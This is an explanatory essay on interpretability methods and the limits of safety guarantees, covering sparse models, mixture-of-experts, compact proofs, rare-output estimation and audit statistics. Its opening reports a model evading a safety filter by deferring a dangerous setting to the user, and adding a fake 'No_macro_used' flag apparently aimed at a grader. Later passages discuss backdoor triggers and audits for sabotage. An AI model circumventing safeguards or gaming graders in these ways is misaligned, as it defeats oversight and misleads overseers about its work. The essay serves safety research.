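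Verbal descriptions can correct an overly simple reading of latents. After a safety filter stopped Mythos Preview from adding a dangerous setting to a script, the model planned to have the user add it later. Features for secrecy and violating policy were active, which looks like deliberate wrongdoing, but the verbalizer described the model as treating the workaround as a legitimate part of the task. Anthropic concludes that the features indicated that the model was getting around a check, but not that it considered this wrong.

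It is hard to know which tool to believe here, because nobody planted the behaviour and there is no known answer to check against. A fluent description is also more persuasive than a list of latents, whether or not it is accurate. AuditBench offers some independent evidence, since its researchers knew the right answers. Activation oracles were one of the two best tools that used activations, and they beat chat alone on eight of the 14 behaviours. They found the bias about AI regulation in 14 of 16 runs, compared with eight for the dictionary on the same model. But their raw output was too long and noisy for the agent to use without several stages of filtering, and the methods that generated varied prompts did better overall.

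Even an accurate description may not explain what the model does. In one training episode, Mythos Preview used macros after being told not to, then added an unused variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The verbalizer and several features suggested that the model was representing a grader. Anthropic says it did not test whether that representation caused the behaviour.

By Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic was stating more firmly that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive as it takes them. The evidence supports the narrower but still useful claim that the model's activations represent those actions as transgressive.

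Many of these assessments also use Claude models to sort transcripts, grade behaviour or interpret activations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8’s system card*, an outside critique, argues that when evaluators come largely from one family of models, their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates test awareness and states some verdicts more confidently than the methods justify, but it does not claim that the model is unsafe.

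## Can models be built with less superposition?

Researchers use dictionaries to try to find the features of an already trained model. Developers could instead train a model without superposition or, as Elhage and colleagues also suggest, train one with less superposition and then decode the superposition that remains.

In toy models, training without superposition is easy. Adding a penalty on the size of the hidden activations removes it, in effect by making the network drop its less important features, but the loss rises. Elhage and colleagues expect the cost to be large in language models, because superposition saves most when features are rare and language models know about a great many rare things. A model without superposition might therefore need several times as many neurons to perform as well. (If Cammarata is right that ordinary neurons are already readable, some of this cost may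 be unnecessary.)

Removing a little superposition should raise the loss much less than removing all of it, because training presumably settles on an amount where small changes barely affect the loss. If the loss rises with the square of the reduction, for example, removing a tenth of the superposition raises it only a hundredth as much as removing all of it. Such a small reduction might make the model easier to decode, but most of the superposition would remain.

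The expected cost of reducing superposition also depends on how many neurons a model can have for a given amount of computation, because developers pay for computation rather than neurons. In an ordinary model, every neuron uses computation on every token, even a neuron for German when the text is French. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model divides its neurons into blocks called experts, and a small component called the router chooses a few experts for each token, so the model can have many more neurons for about the same computation.

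Ideally, a model would use compute only for active neurons. It could then replace a neuron that handles two rare features with two separate neurons, which would avoid interference between the features. This would take almost no extra compute, because the two neurons would seldom be active together. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models run only some of their neurons on each input, so Elhage and colleagues expect them to have less superposition. They offer this as a reason to think that competitive models without superposition may be possible, not as a recommendation of MoE models in particular.

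### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary "dense" transformer, each neuron can read from and write to every coordinate of the vector that passes between layers. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited these connections in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by keeping most weights at zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

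The OpenAI team trained its models on Python code. After each training step, it kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number it kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task while every other part of the model was frozen at its average activation. At equal loss, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on its task, so the model needed that circuit.

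One circuit closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is active on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. When the string has to close, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to attend to the opening mark.
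3. The head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the current token.
4. A positive value leads the model to predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The researchers predicted that a long nested list would therefore make the model close only one bracket, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

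A safety guarantee needs results like this, because knowledge of the mechanism correctly predicted behaviour on a new type of input. But the researchers knew which task they were explaining. The six main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to trace the circuit without data from the task. Someone listing every mechanism would have to trace circuits for tasks nobody had thought of. Even with the task known, each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took a researcher about a day, and they had chosen ones that looked simple.

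### How many of the remaining weights can people explain?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) sampled nonzero weights rather than choosing tasks in advance. They set each weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then proposed short rules describing those places, such as "the context contains a verb of speaking".

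To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed only if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The rule could apply to no more than half of the text, which excluded empty descriptions such as "always". It also had to work on text the language model had not seen.

| Model | Sampled nonzero weights with a reliable description |
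|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model with the same design and training text | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still had no reliable description. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sensibly leave out the zero weights, which make up about 99% of that model and do nothing. Counting them as explained would raise its score from 15% to more than 99%. Among the weights with the largest effect on the sparse models' loss, about a quarter passed the test. Many of the others have almost no effect on average but, like rare features, may still matter in some cases.

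The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better methods could reduce this gap, but some of it will probably remain, because chips are fastest at multiplying large solid blocks of numbers, and the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. Gao and colleagues say their models are unlikely ever to match the abilities of the best dense models.

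Making a sparse model larger while keeping its number of nonzero weights fixed makes it both more capable and easier to interpret. But in November 2026, Barez and colleagues wrote that it was still a challenge to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, has about 1.5 billion weights.

### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

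Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model as a guide to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between the two models' activations at each layer. The training aims to let a computation start in one model and finish in the other with little change to the prediction.

Researchers can then change a node they understand in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the dense model. Changing the sparse model's node for quote type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar change to a node for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. All the models in these two tests had only four layers.

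Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged model only on a narrow subject, such as deception or refusal, which might support a safety case. This seems more realistic than rebuilding a whole frontier model in sparse form. However, they note that each bridge is itself a kind of sparse autoencoder, so reconstruction error returns. If a bridge fails to translate a mechanism of the dense model, an auditor who studies only the sparse model will miss that mechanism.

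### Limiting how many neurons are active

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) restricted the activations rather than the weights. In their five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Descriptions of its neurons were 86.6% accurate at predicting when the neurons would be active, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons, which fits the prediction that superposition lets a model use fewer neurons.

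Even with clean neurons, this model still has superposition elsewhere. Each layer has 32 neurons for every dimension of the shared vector, so the neurons' output directions must overlap there, as they do in GPT-2 XL.

Still, the model is useful for research. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that even an uncompetitive model without superposition could provide known features for checking other methods. Korznikov and colleagues used their model's neurons this way. They trained a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct one layer's output and gave it the correct number of latents and of active latents. The cosine similarity between a neuron's true output direction and the closest latent averaged only 0.465, or an angle of about 62 degrees. A transcoder, which predicts the layer's output from its input, averaged 0.709, or about 45 degrees.

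This result is discouraging for decoding features after training, because researchers studying an ordinary model don't know how many latents to use. It comes from one small model, but the transcoder's advantage also appeared with other dictionary designs and sparsity levels.

### Do mixture-of-experts models have less superposition?

MoE models are already competitive and widely used. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction about them by adding experts to the toy model. They compared a dense network with 100 features and 20 dimensions to networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among four, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts held fewer features per dimension. The dense network had the lowest loss, but the gap became small with many experts.

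In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) trained probes for 58 concepts on 12 real language models, using between one and 64 neurons per probe. If a single neuron predicts a concept almost as well as 64 do, the model has probably not spread that concept over many neurons. One-neuron probes often did nearly as well as 64-neuron probes on mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, but much worse on dense models. The difference from dense models was larger for MoE models that used a smaller share of their experts on each token. Total size doesn't seem to explain it, because an MoE model with 7 billion parameters, of which it uses about 1 billion per token, did better on this measure than a dense model with 7 billion.

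The comparison probably favours MoE models somewhat. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so fewer inputs unrelated to the concept could activate its neurons. They reported the best expert for each concept. A high score shows only that some neuron tracks the concept, whereas a complete list requires every neuron to have a known role. The concepts were mostly common ones, such as parts of speech and features of computer code.

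If each expert did one job, an auditor could list experts instead of neurons, which would be far less work. Herbst and colleagues had a language model describe hundreds of experts, and most descriptions predicted well which texts activated the expert. One expert closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. But *RouterInterp* (2026) finds that each expert has many unrelated roles.

These findings may be compatible. Herbst and colleagues based each description on the 20 texts to which the expert contributed most, so they could have missed its lesser roles. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) gives a reason to expect such roles. The router scores experts with a linear function of the activation, so it sends tokens with similar activations to similar experts, whether or not a person would group those tokens together. In deeper layers, the model can use exactly the same experts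 to read texts on unrelated subjects.

Using more and smaller experts may help. RouterInterp cites earlier work in which routing became easier to interpret as the number of experts grew. But Herbst and colleagues do not claim that current experts are free of superposition, and they think it may also occur between experts. They advise against using interpretability alone as a safety guarantee. MoE models may leave an auditor with fewer things to untangle, but they don't provide a complete list of them.

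### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and splits its weights, instead of its activations, into simple components. Shi and colleagues classify it separately from dictionaries and probes. Two versions from 2025 are attribution-based parameter decomposition, by Braun and colleagues, and stochastic parameter decomposition, by Bushnaq and colleagues. Both represent the weights as a sum of components, with the aim that only a few matter for any one input.

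A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows the idea. Suppose its weights are

W = [3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

where a semicolon separates the rows. The first component responds to the sum of the inputs and the second to their difference. On the input (1, 1), the first component gives the whole output, (4, 4), and the second gives nothing. On (1, −1), only the second contributes, giving (2, −2). Each component has a clear role, although all four of the original weights take part in both.

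There are infinitely many ways to split the same weights. For instance, W also equals [3 0; 0 3] + [0 1; 1 0], but both components matter on both inputs. Preferring components that are rarely needed together selects the first split.

However, the best split depends on the data. If the only inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), it would be better to split by columns, [3 0; 1 0] + [0 1; 0 3], because each input would then need only one component. A decomposition trained on ordinary text could therefore badly divide a mechanism that acts only on inputs missing from that text.

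In principle, the method has an important advantage over dictionaries. If the components add up exactly to the original weights, no part of the model is missing, so a harmful mechanism must be somewhere in the components. An auditor would still have to recognise it, and it could be spread over several of them. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also raise the concern that the components may reflect the decomposition's training objective rather than the model's own computation, which applies to dictionaries too. As of July 2026, they wrote that the field had yet to identify an interpretable way to divide the weights of dense models.

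## Can bounds be proved without listing every feature?

A proof about a model can cover parts that nobody understands by assuming they behave as badly as possible. If the model still performs acceptably under that assumption, the guarantee holds however many features remain unlisted. Researchers have proved useful bounds this way for very small networks, but for larger networks the assumption has so far been too pessimistic to give useful ones.

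A guarantee in this strict sense is a theorem that a model's average score on a precisely defined measure, over precisely defined inputs, is at least some number.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one attention head, no neurons and about 8,300 parameters. The models average 99.92% accuracy.

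The simplest way to prove a bound on a model's accuracy is to run the model on every possible input. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. It is feasible for a model with 16.8 million possible inputs, but a language model has far too many. A compact proof uses an explanation of how the model works to reach a bound with much less calculation.

Gross and colleagues found that their models attend more to larger numbers, then copy the number they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so a number five below the maximum gets about 1/480 as much as the maximum.

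Because of the mathematics of attention, it is then enough to check a smaller set of simpler inputs. Suppose the input is 7, 12, 50, 30. If the model is right on every simpler input made from the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as 7, 7, 50, 30 or 12, 12, 50, 30, it must also be right on the original. Checking only the simpler inputs takes about 4 million times less computation than checking every input.

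| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proved accuracy (average over models) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Group the simpler inputs and check the worst case in each group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for parts that vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |
| A similar short proof with a crude error limit for one component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

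The shorter proofs give weaker bounds because they combine worst cases that never occur together. For example, suppose an output is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y is between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0. But taking the minimum of each part separately gives 0 and −10, which proves only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues moved the predictable component of one part into the other before taking the minimums, which raised the bound from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

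An incorrect explanation can weaken the bound but not make it false. The proof shows that the calculation never overstates the accuracy of any model of this type, even if the explanation doesn't fit that model.

Even the 95.3% bound would be a weak safety claim, because it leaves about 790,000 inputs unproved and a harmful behaviour could occur on any of them. A proof of this kind would have to cover 99.9999% of inputs to show that a behaviour occurs on fewer than one input in a million.

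### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify "structureless noise," the part of a computation in which nobody can find a pattern, as a major obstacle. Its actual effect may be tiny, but a proof has to allow for the worst way the errors could combine.

In their models, a product of four matrices largely determines how much attention each number gets. One simple pattern in this product is about 620 times as strong as the next, so replacing the product with that pattern causes little error. Simplifying each of the four matrices separately would reduce the computation the proof needs even further. But assuming that the four small errors combine in the worst way gives a limit on the total error that is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which makes the accuracy bound trivial.

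Interference causes the same problem. In the earlier example of Vompa's linear decoder, 100 active features typically caused a false reading of about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for the worst case of 1. A researcher who had a complete list of features, and knew which of them can be active together, might be able to rule out the worst combinations. With an incomplete list, she can still write a valid compact proof, but superposition makes the bound looser, possibly too loose to be useful.

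Error limits also grow with depth. Suppose each layer can at most double the error it receives and adds a new error of up to 0.01. After 12 layers, the limit is 0.01 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048), or about 41, even if the actual errors mostly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that real networks often have no short explanation of why errors don't build up, in which case a short proof could not use one to lower the limit.

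### Proofs for larger models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) later extended compact proofs to networks with neurons, using transformers that add two numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had checked what the neurons did by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one rectangle.

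The widths of the rectangles and the steepest slope of the curve limit how far the rectangles' total area can be from the true area. The researchers used this result from calculus to bound the neurons' error without running every input. If the rectangles are evenly spaced, doubling the number of neurons halves the limit. Many small errors therefore need not make a bound useless if researchers understand the structure behind them.

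Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to test competing explanations of the group-operation networks mentioned earlier. For networks that combine rearrangements of five objects, they used their own explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every input. The two earlier explanations gave no useful bound. For the other 55% of networks, their explanation may be incomplete, or the bound from the proof may be too loose.

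In all these cases, people had to write a proof for each kind of model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes a way to generate proofs from a crosscoder, a dictionary whose latents reconstruct the activations of several layers at once. The paper's main test model, TinyStories-33M, writes simple stories and, with 33 million parameters, is far larger than the models of Gross and colleagues. But the bound for the whole model is vacuous, meaning it rules nothing out, and only the bounds within single layers of neurons are informative.

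Much of the error in these proofs comes from interactions between features. To save calculation, the proof approximates each neuron's response using only the feature that affects it most. If a neuron receives 3 from one feature, and 1, 1 and −2 from three others, the last three cancel, but a proof that doesn't add them up has to allow for an error of 4. In ordinary crosscoders, on average, the strongest feature accounts for only 30% of the total strength at a neuron. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with an increase of about 25%.

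Interaction is broader than interference, since two features at right angles can still interact if the same neuron takes input from both. Superposition makes interactions hard to avoid because a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature.

The interactions may also help find problems. In a version of the model with a planted trigger, the trigger and part of the unwanted response had unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training text contained no examples of the planted behaviour.

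*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that compact proofs still work only on small models. The same is true of a related method that finds circuits and proves that they agree with the model over a whole region of inputs.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is trying to replace proofs with heuristic estimates, which are best guesses based on what is known about a model's structure. These estimates treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason not to. For the 100 interfering features, a heuristic estimate would give the typical 0.1 instead of the worst-case 1. The estimate may be wrong, and new information about the model can change it.

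Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, illustrate the idea with SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output, but if we treat the function's output as random, we can estimate the probability of the chosen one as 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Since nobody has proved that such estimates are right, researchers judge them by their accuracy. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) proposes that an estimate of a model's loss that uses no samples should be at least as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC's *Competing with sampling* calls this aim more concrete than the group's previous goals.

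Meeting this standard would not require a human-readable list of features. According to 4o4-ai's *Competing with sampling*, a second-hand summary, ARC accepts explanations as large as the model and incomprehensible to humans, provided an algorithm can use them to estimate the model's outputs. This avoids having to label features, but the explanation must still include whatever makes a rare behaviour likely.

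### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton tested several ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs in language models with one, two and four layers. They generated inputs by choosing each token independently from a fixed distribution, such as one based on Python code. They then estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token.

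The researchers first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs for each of eight distributions, then selected tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, usually too few to see a selected token even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which generates inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for the change. Suppose the event happens exactly when a certain token comes first, which has a probability of 1 in a million. A researcher could put that token first in half of her samples and count each resulting event as 2 millionths of an event. The average is then 1 in a million, which matches the true probability. The simpler method adjusts each token separately, while the other can also find combinations of tokens that work together.

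A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, extrapolates from activations by splitting the model's final activation into two uncorrelated parts and treating them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. If the event requires both parts to be unusually large, and each is large once in 10,000 inputs, the method can estimate a probability of 1 in 100 million even if the event never occurs in the real samples.

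Both importance sampling methods did better than this extrapolation, which did better than a simple method based on a bell curve. The bell curve method was barely better than guessing the same probability for every token. The simpler importance sampling method worked best on the smaller models, and the other worked best on the larger ones.

The scoring rule penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which makes sense for safety. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, the penalty is

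p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of about 6.7, while one ten times too high gets about 1.4. But Wu and Hilton adjusted the methods' raw estimates before scoring them, using the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone auditing a real model usually wouldn't have such probabilities for the behaviour that worries her.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If a search can't find the trigger, importance sampling gives an estimate of zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that this often happens for the rarest outputs. This error is especially dangerous because an estimate of zero looks like evidence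 of safety.

Extrapolation can fail too, since uncorrelated parts aren't necessarily independent. In the example above, suppose a trigger occurring once in a million inputs makes both parts large. The true probability is then about 1 in a million, but the estimate is likely to stay near 1 in 100 million because the 65,000 samples probably don't include the trigger. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* found that ordinary models mainly produce overestimates instead. But a hidden trigger would be an unlisted mechanism that breaks the independence assumption.

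The same paper proposes dividing a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. If each of eight steps has a 10% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of all eight is 1 in 100 million. Each step is common enough to estimate from a modest sample.

### Small models as test cases

ARC has continued this work on much smaller networks than those Wu and Hilton studied. It reports fairly general methods that are competitive with sampling on problems it can express as averages of random products. It also launched a public contest to improve its estimates for multilayer perceptrons (MLPs, simple networks made of layers of neurons) with random weights. 4o4-ai says ARC has also made progress towards matching sampling on trained two-layer MLPs, which are probably a harder test because training can create dependencies that random weights lack.

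In early 2026, ARC released *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks meant as test cases for attempts to understand models completely. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. According to 4o4-ai's *AlgZoo*, another second-hand summary, the largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

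*AlgZoo* says the field is not close to fully understanding the models in its collection. It argues that understanding a network with a few hundred parameters will probably have to become quite easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions.

Gross and colleagues could prove useful bounds for models with 8,300 parameters because a lower bound on accuracy can be useful without being tight, and because their models solve the task in an unusually simple way. ARC's standard for full understanding is stricter.

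### Bounding the effect of ignored detail

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose another way to deal with unlisted features. They want to describe a network at a chosen level of detail and limit the influence of everything finer. The idea comes from renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to relate descriptions of a system at different scales.

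A magnet, for example, contains many tiny magnetic units. A physicist can replace each small block of units with a single average unit, adjust the strength of the forces between blocks, and repeat. Physicists call a detail "irrelevant" if its effect shrinks with each step and "relevant" if its effect grows. An effect that halves at every step falls below a thousandth of its original size after ten steps. If the effect doubles instead, leaving it out at the start would make the description badly wrong.

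To guarantee safety, researchers would have to show that everything they ignored in a network is irrelevant in this sense. They would need a measure of scale for networks, a rule for combining fine details into coarser ones, and a way to tell which parts of the network are "near" each other, since renormalisation relies on interactions being mostly local. The finest detail an interpretability tool can resolve should match the finest structure the network has learned.

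Greenspan and colleagues give feature splitting as a rough example of changing the level of detail. In feature splitting, a latent for scientists might split into latents for Einstein, Turing and others. If researchers could prove that these finer distinctions hardly affect a given behaviour, they wouldn't need to list every finer latent.

So far, this is a research agenda. Greenspan and colleagues conjecture that neural networks organise features by scale, but do not claim that networks meet the strict conditions for renormalisation. They cite some supporting evidence, such as directions along which activations hardly vary. They consider image generators that gradually remove noise one of the clearest examples of similar behaviour, but the scale there is simply the amount of noise. For language models, they list several candidate scales and expect researchers will have to discover the right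 one.

Low variance is also a poor sign that a direction can be ignored, because a rare feature can have low variance and still strongly affect the model's behaviour. For example, a single token that triggers a backdoor is a fine detail of the input, but it changes how the model behaves from then on. In renormalisation terms, the token would be highly relevant, and a useful method would have to detect this without having seen the trigger.

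### What exactly would the proof be about?

Even a perfect proof applies only to the property that someone has formally specified. Gross and colleagues say their approach can cover any aspect of performance that has a formal specification. Such a specification exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for harm to people. A theorem about harm from a language model would therefore have to use a proxy, and the model could still cause harm that the proxy leaves out.

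Wu and Hilton reply that formal definitions can cover more than they seem to. For example, we could define "the model writes buggy code" as the event that GPT-4, when asked whether the code has bugs, ends its answer with "YES". This is precise enough for a proof or an estimate. But a bound on it would not account for bugs that GPT-4 misses, and training a model to lower the estimate might teach it to write code that fools GPT-4.

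Proofs are often least useful for the properties that are easiest to specify. Wu and Hilton note of their own experiments that a developer worried about a single output token could simply filter it out. More concerning behaviours, such as carrying out a harmful plan, involve long texts and interactions with the outside world.

The inputs need a specification too. Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to anything the model might encounter in use. Suppose inputs from real use make up only a billionth of that distribution. To guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in real use, researchers would have to bound the rate over the whole distribution at 1 in 10 trillion. They would also need a definition of catastrophe so strict that strange but harmless inputs could never satisfy it.

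Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI", an approach David Dalrymple and colleagues set out in 2024, try to specify acceptable effects on the world instead of acceptable outputs. They would then use a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world to prove that, within the model, the AI system meets this specification or has at most a stated probability of failing to. This seems most practical where engineers already have good models and clear limits, as with the pressure in a chemical reactor. Adequately modeling what happens when a chatbot advises millions of people is much harder, and a proof based on a poor model could be valid even though the system was dangerous.

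## What would count as enough coverage?

How much coverage is enough depends on the claim. Researchers can show that a model contains a flattery circuit just by finding one. But to show that it very probably contains no mechanism for sabotage, they need to know how often their methods would miss such a mechanism, and reconstruction scores don't measure that.

### Coverage of what?

Coverage can be a share of at least six things:

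| Share of | How researchers measure it | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts on a list | Check which concepts have their own latent | The dictionary has entries for these concepts |
| Activation variance | Compare activations with their reconstructions | The dictionary approximates typical activations |
| Loss | Run the model on the reconstructions | The dictionary keeps most of what the model needs to predict ordinary text |
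| Causal effect on a named behaviour | Disable a mechanism and see how often the behaviour stops | This mechanism produces most of the behaviour on the tested inputs |
| The range of inputs | Compare the tested inputs with those the model will meet | The behaviour is rarer than a stated rate on inputs of these kinds |
| Planted problems | Count how many hidden flaws auditors find | An audit would probably have found a flaw of this type |

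Metrics based on concepts, variance and loss are useful for comparing dictionaries, but none of them measures the probability that an auditor would notice a harmful mechanism.

Measuring the share of a causal effect that a mechanism accounts for is more informative about behaviour that researchers have already seen. If disabling a mechanism stops 95% of a model's flattering answers without damaging the model in other ways, that mechanism is responsible for most of its flattery on those inputs. But if nobody has caught the model sabotaging its work, researchers have no cases from which to calculate a mechanism's share unless they plant the problem themselves.

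A claim may depend on more than one of these shares. Suppose auditors find 90% of the flaws that show up on the inputs they test, but 20% of real flaws show up only on other inputs. Their chance of finding a given real flaw is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%.

### Illustration 1: a clean audit

Suppose that 5% of models of some type have a serious hidden flaw. An audit finds the flaw in 75% of the flawed models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones. (These numbers are hypothetical.) For 1,000 models, the average results would be:

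| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 flawed models | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 950 harmless models | 95 | 855 |

A clean result lowers the probability of a flaw from 5% to 12.5/867.5, or about 1.4%. That is useful evidence, but a developer who would not release a model with a 5% chance of a serious flaw might not accept 1.4% either. An alarm raises the probability to 37.5/132.5, or about 28%, so most alarms would be false.

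For a clean result to lower the probability of a flaw to 0.1%, the audit would have to miss only about 1.7% of flaws, instead of 25%. Reducing false alarms would hardly help, because even with none, a clean result would leave a 1.3% probability of a flaw.

Researchers would need about 175 planted-flaw audits without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1.7%. If the true rate were 1.7%, the chance of finding all of n planted flaws would be 0.983ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about n = 175. If one flaw were missed, they would need about 275 audits.

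These requirements also depend on how likely the flaw was before the audit:

| Probability before the audit | Highest miss rate that allows 0.1% after a clean result | Planted-problem audits needed, without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9% | about 33 |
| 5% | 1.7% | about 175 |
| 20% | 0.36% | about 830 |

Nobody knows the right starting probability for a new kind of model. A developer who assumes 1% instead of 20% needs about a twenty-fifth as many audits, so developers have an incentive to be optimistic.

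Existing audits are far from this standard. The best tool in AuditBench missed the planted behaviour in 42% of runs, about 25 times the rate this illustration allows. AuditBench also has only 14 distinct behaviours, and testing four models with the same behaviour doesn't give four independent results.

The planted flaws also have to resemble the real one. If 10% of real flaws belong to a type that nobody planted and the audit can't detect, the true miss rate is at least 10%, even if the auditors find all 175 planted flaws. Planting more flaws of the familiar types would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error.

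### Illustration 2: a sample of latents

Suppose a team picks n latents at random from a dictionary, examines each one and finds nothing harmful. If a share p of all the latents were harmful, the chance of this result would be about e^(−np). That falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the team can say with 95% confidence that the harmful share is below 3/n.

Examining 3,000 latents shows only that the harmful share is below 0.1%, so a dictionary of 16 million could still contain up to 16,000 harmful latents. If there is exactly one, the team had about a 0.02% chance of picking it. For a 95% chance, it would need to examine 95% of the dictionary, or 15.2 million latents.

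The same rule is more useful when applied to conversations, such as the 30,000 that the developer samples in the earlier example. If a model deceives users in one conversation in 10,000, users will meet deception at that rate. We can't infer that rate from the share of latents that are harmful, because a single latent might be active in many conversations or in the one that matters most.

A team would probably do better to examine the most suspicious latents first. But those latents are not a random sample, so the team could not apply the rule to the rest of the dictionary. Even if the team examined all 16 million latents and recognised every harmful one, it would have no evidence about features that have no latent.

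### Illustration 3: two dictionaries

Ecologists can estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some, then counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. Researchers could try something similar with dictionaries.

Suppose two dictionaries each find 100 concepts, and 30 of these are the same. The second dictionary has found 30% of the first one's concepts. If it has also found about 30% of all concepts, then the total is

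100 × 100 / 30 ≈ 333

Together, the dictionaries have found 170 different concepts, so about 163 would be missing.

This calculation assumes that every concept is equally easy to find, but in practice dictionaries find common concepts much more easily than rare ones. Suppose there are 120 common concepts, each with a 50% chance of appearing in a dictionary, and 4,000 rare ones, each with a 1% chance. On average, each dictionary finds 60 common concepts and 40 rare ones, and the two dictionaries share 30 common concepts and 0.4 rare ones. The estimate is still about 330, but the true total is 4,120. The researchers would think they had found about half of the concepts when they had actually found about 4%.

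If both dictionaries always missed the rare concepts, the estimate would leave them out, so high agreement can be falsely reassuring. If two dictionaries of 100 concepts each shared 95, the estimated total would be about 105, but both might miss the same concepts because they share a design and training text.

The estimate can also be much too high. In the earlier example of coloured shapes, the two dictionaries would share nothing, so the estimate would suggest an enormous number of missing concepts even though neither dictionary lacks any information. For the same reason, Paulo and Belrose's finding that only 30% of features were shared across seeds can't be used to count the features that both dictionaries missed.

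### Conditions for a narrow claim

These illustrations suggest five conditions for a convincing claim that a harmful mechanism is absent:

1. The claim names a specific behaviour.
2. Researchers have measured the audit's sensitivity to that behaviour.
3. They have tested the part of the activations that their tool doesn't reproduce.
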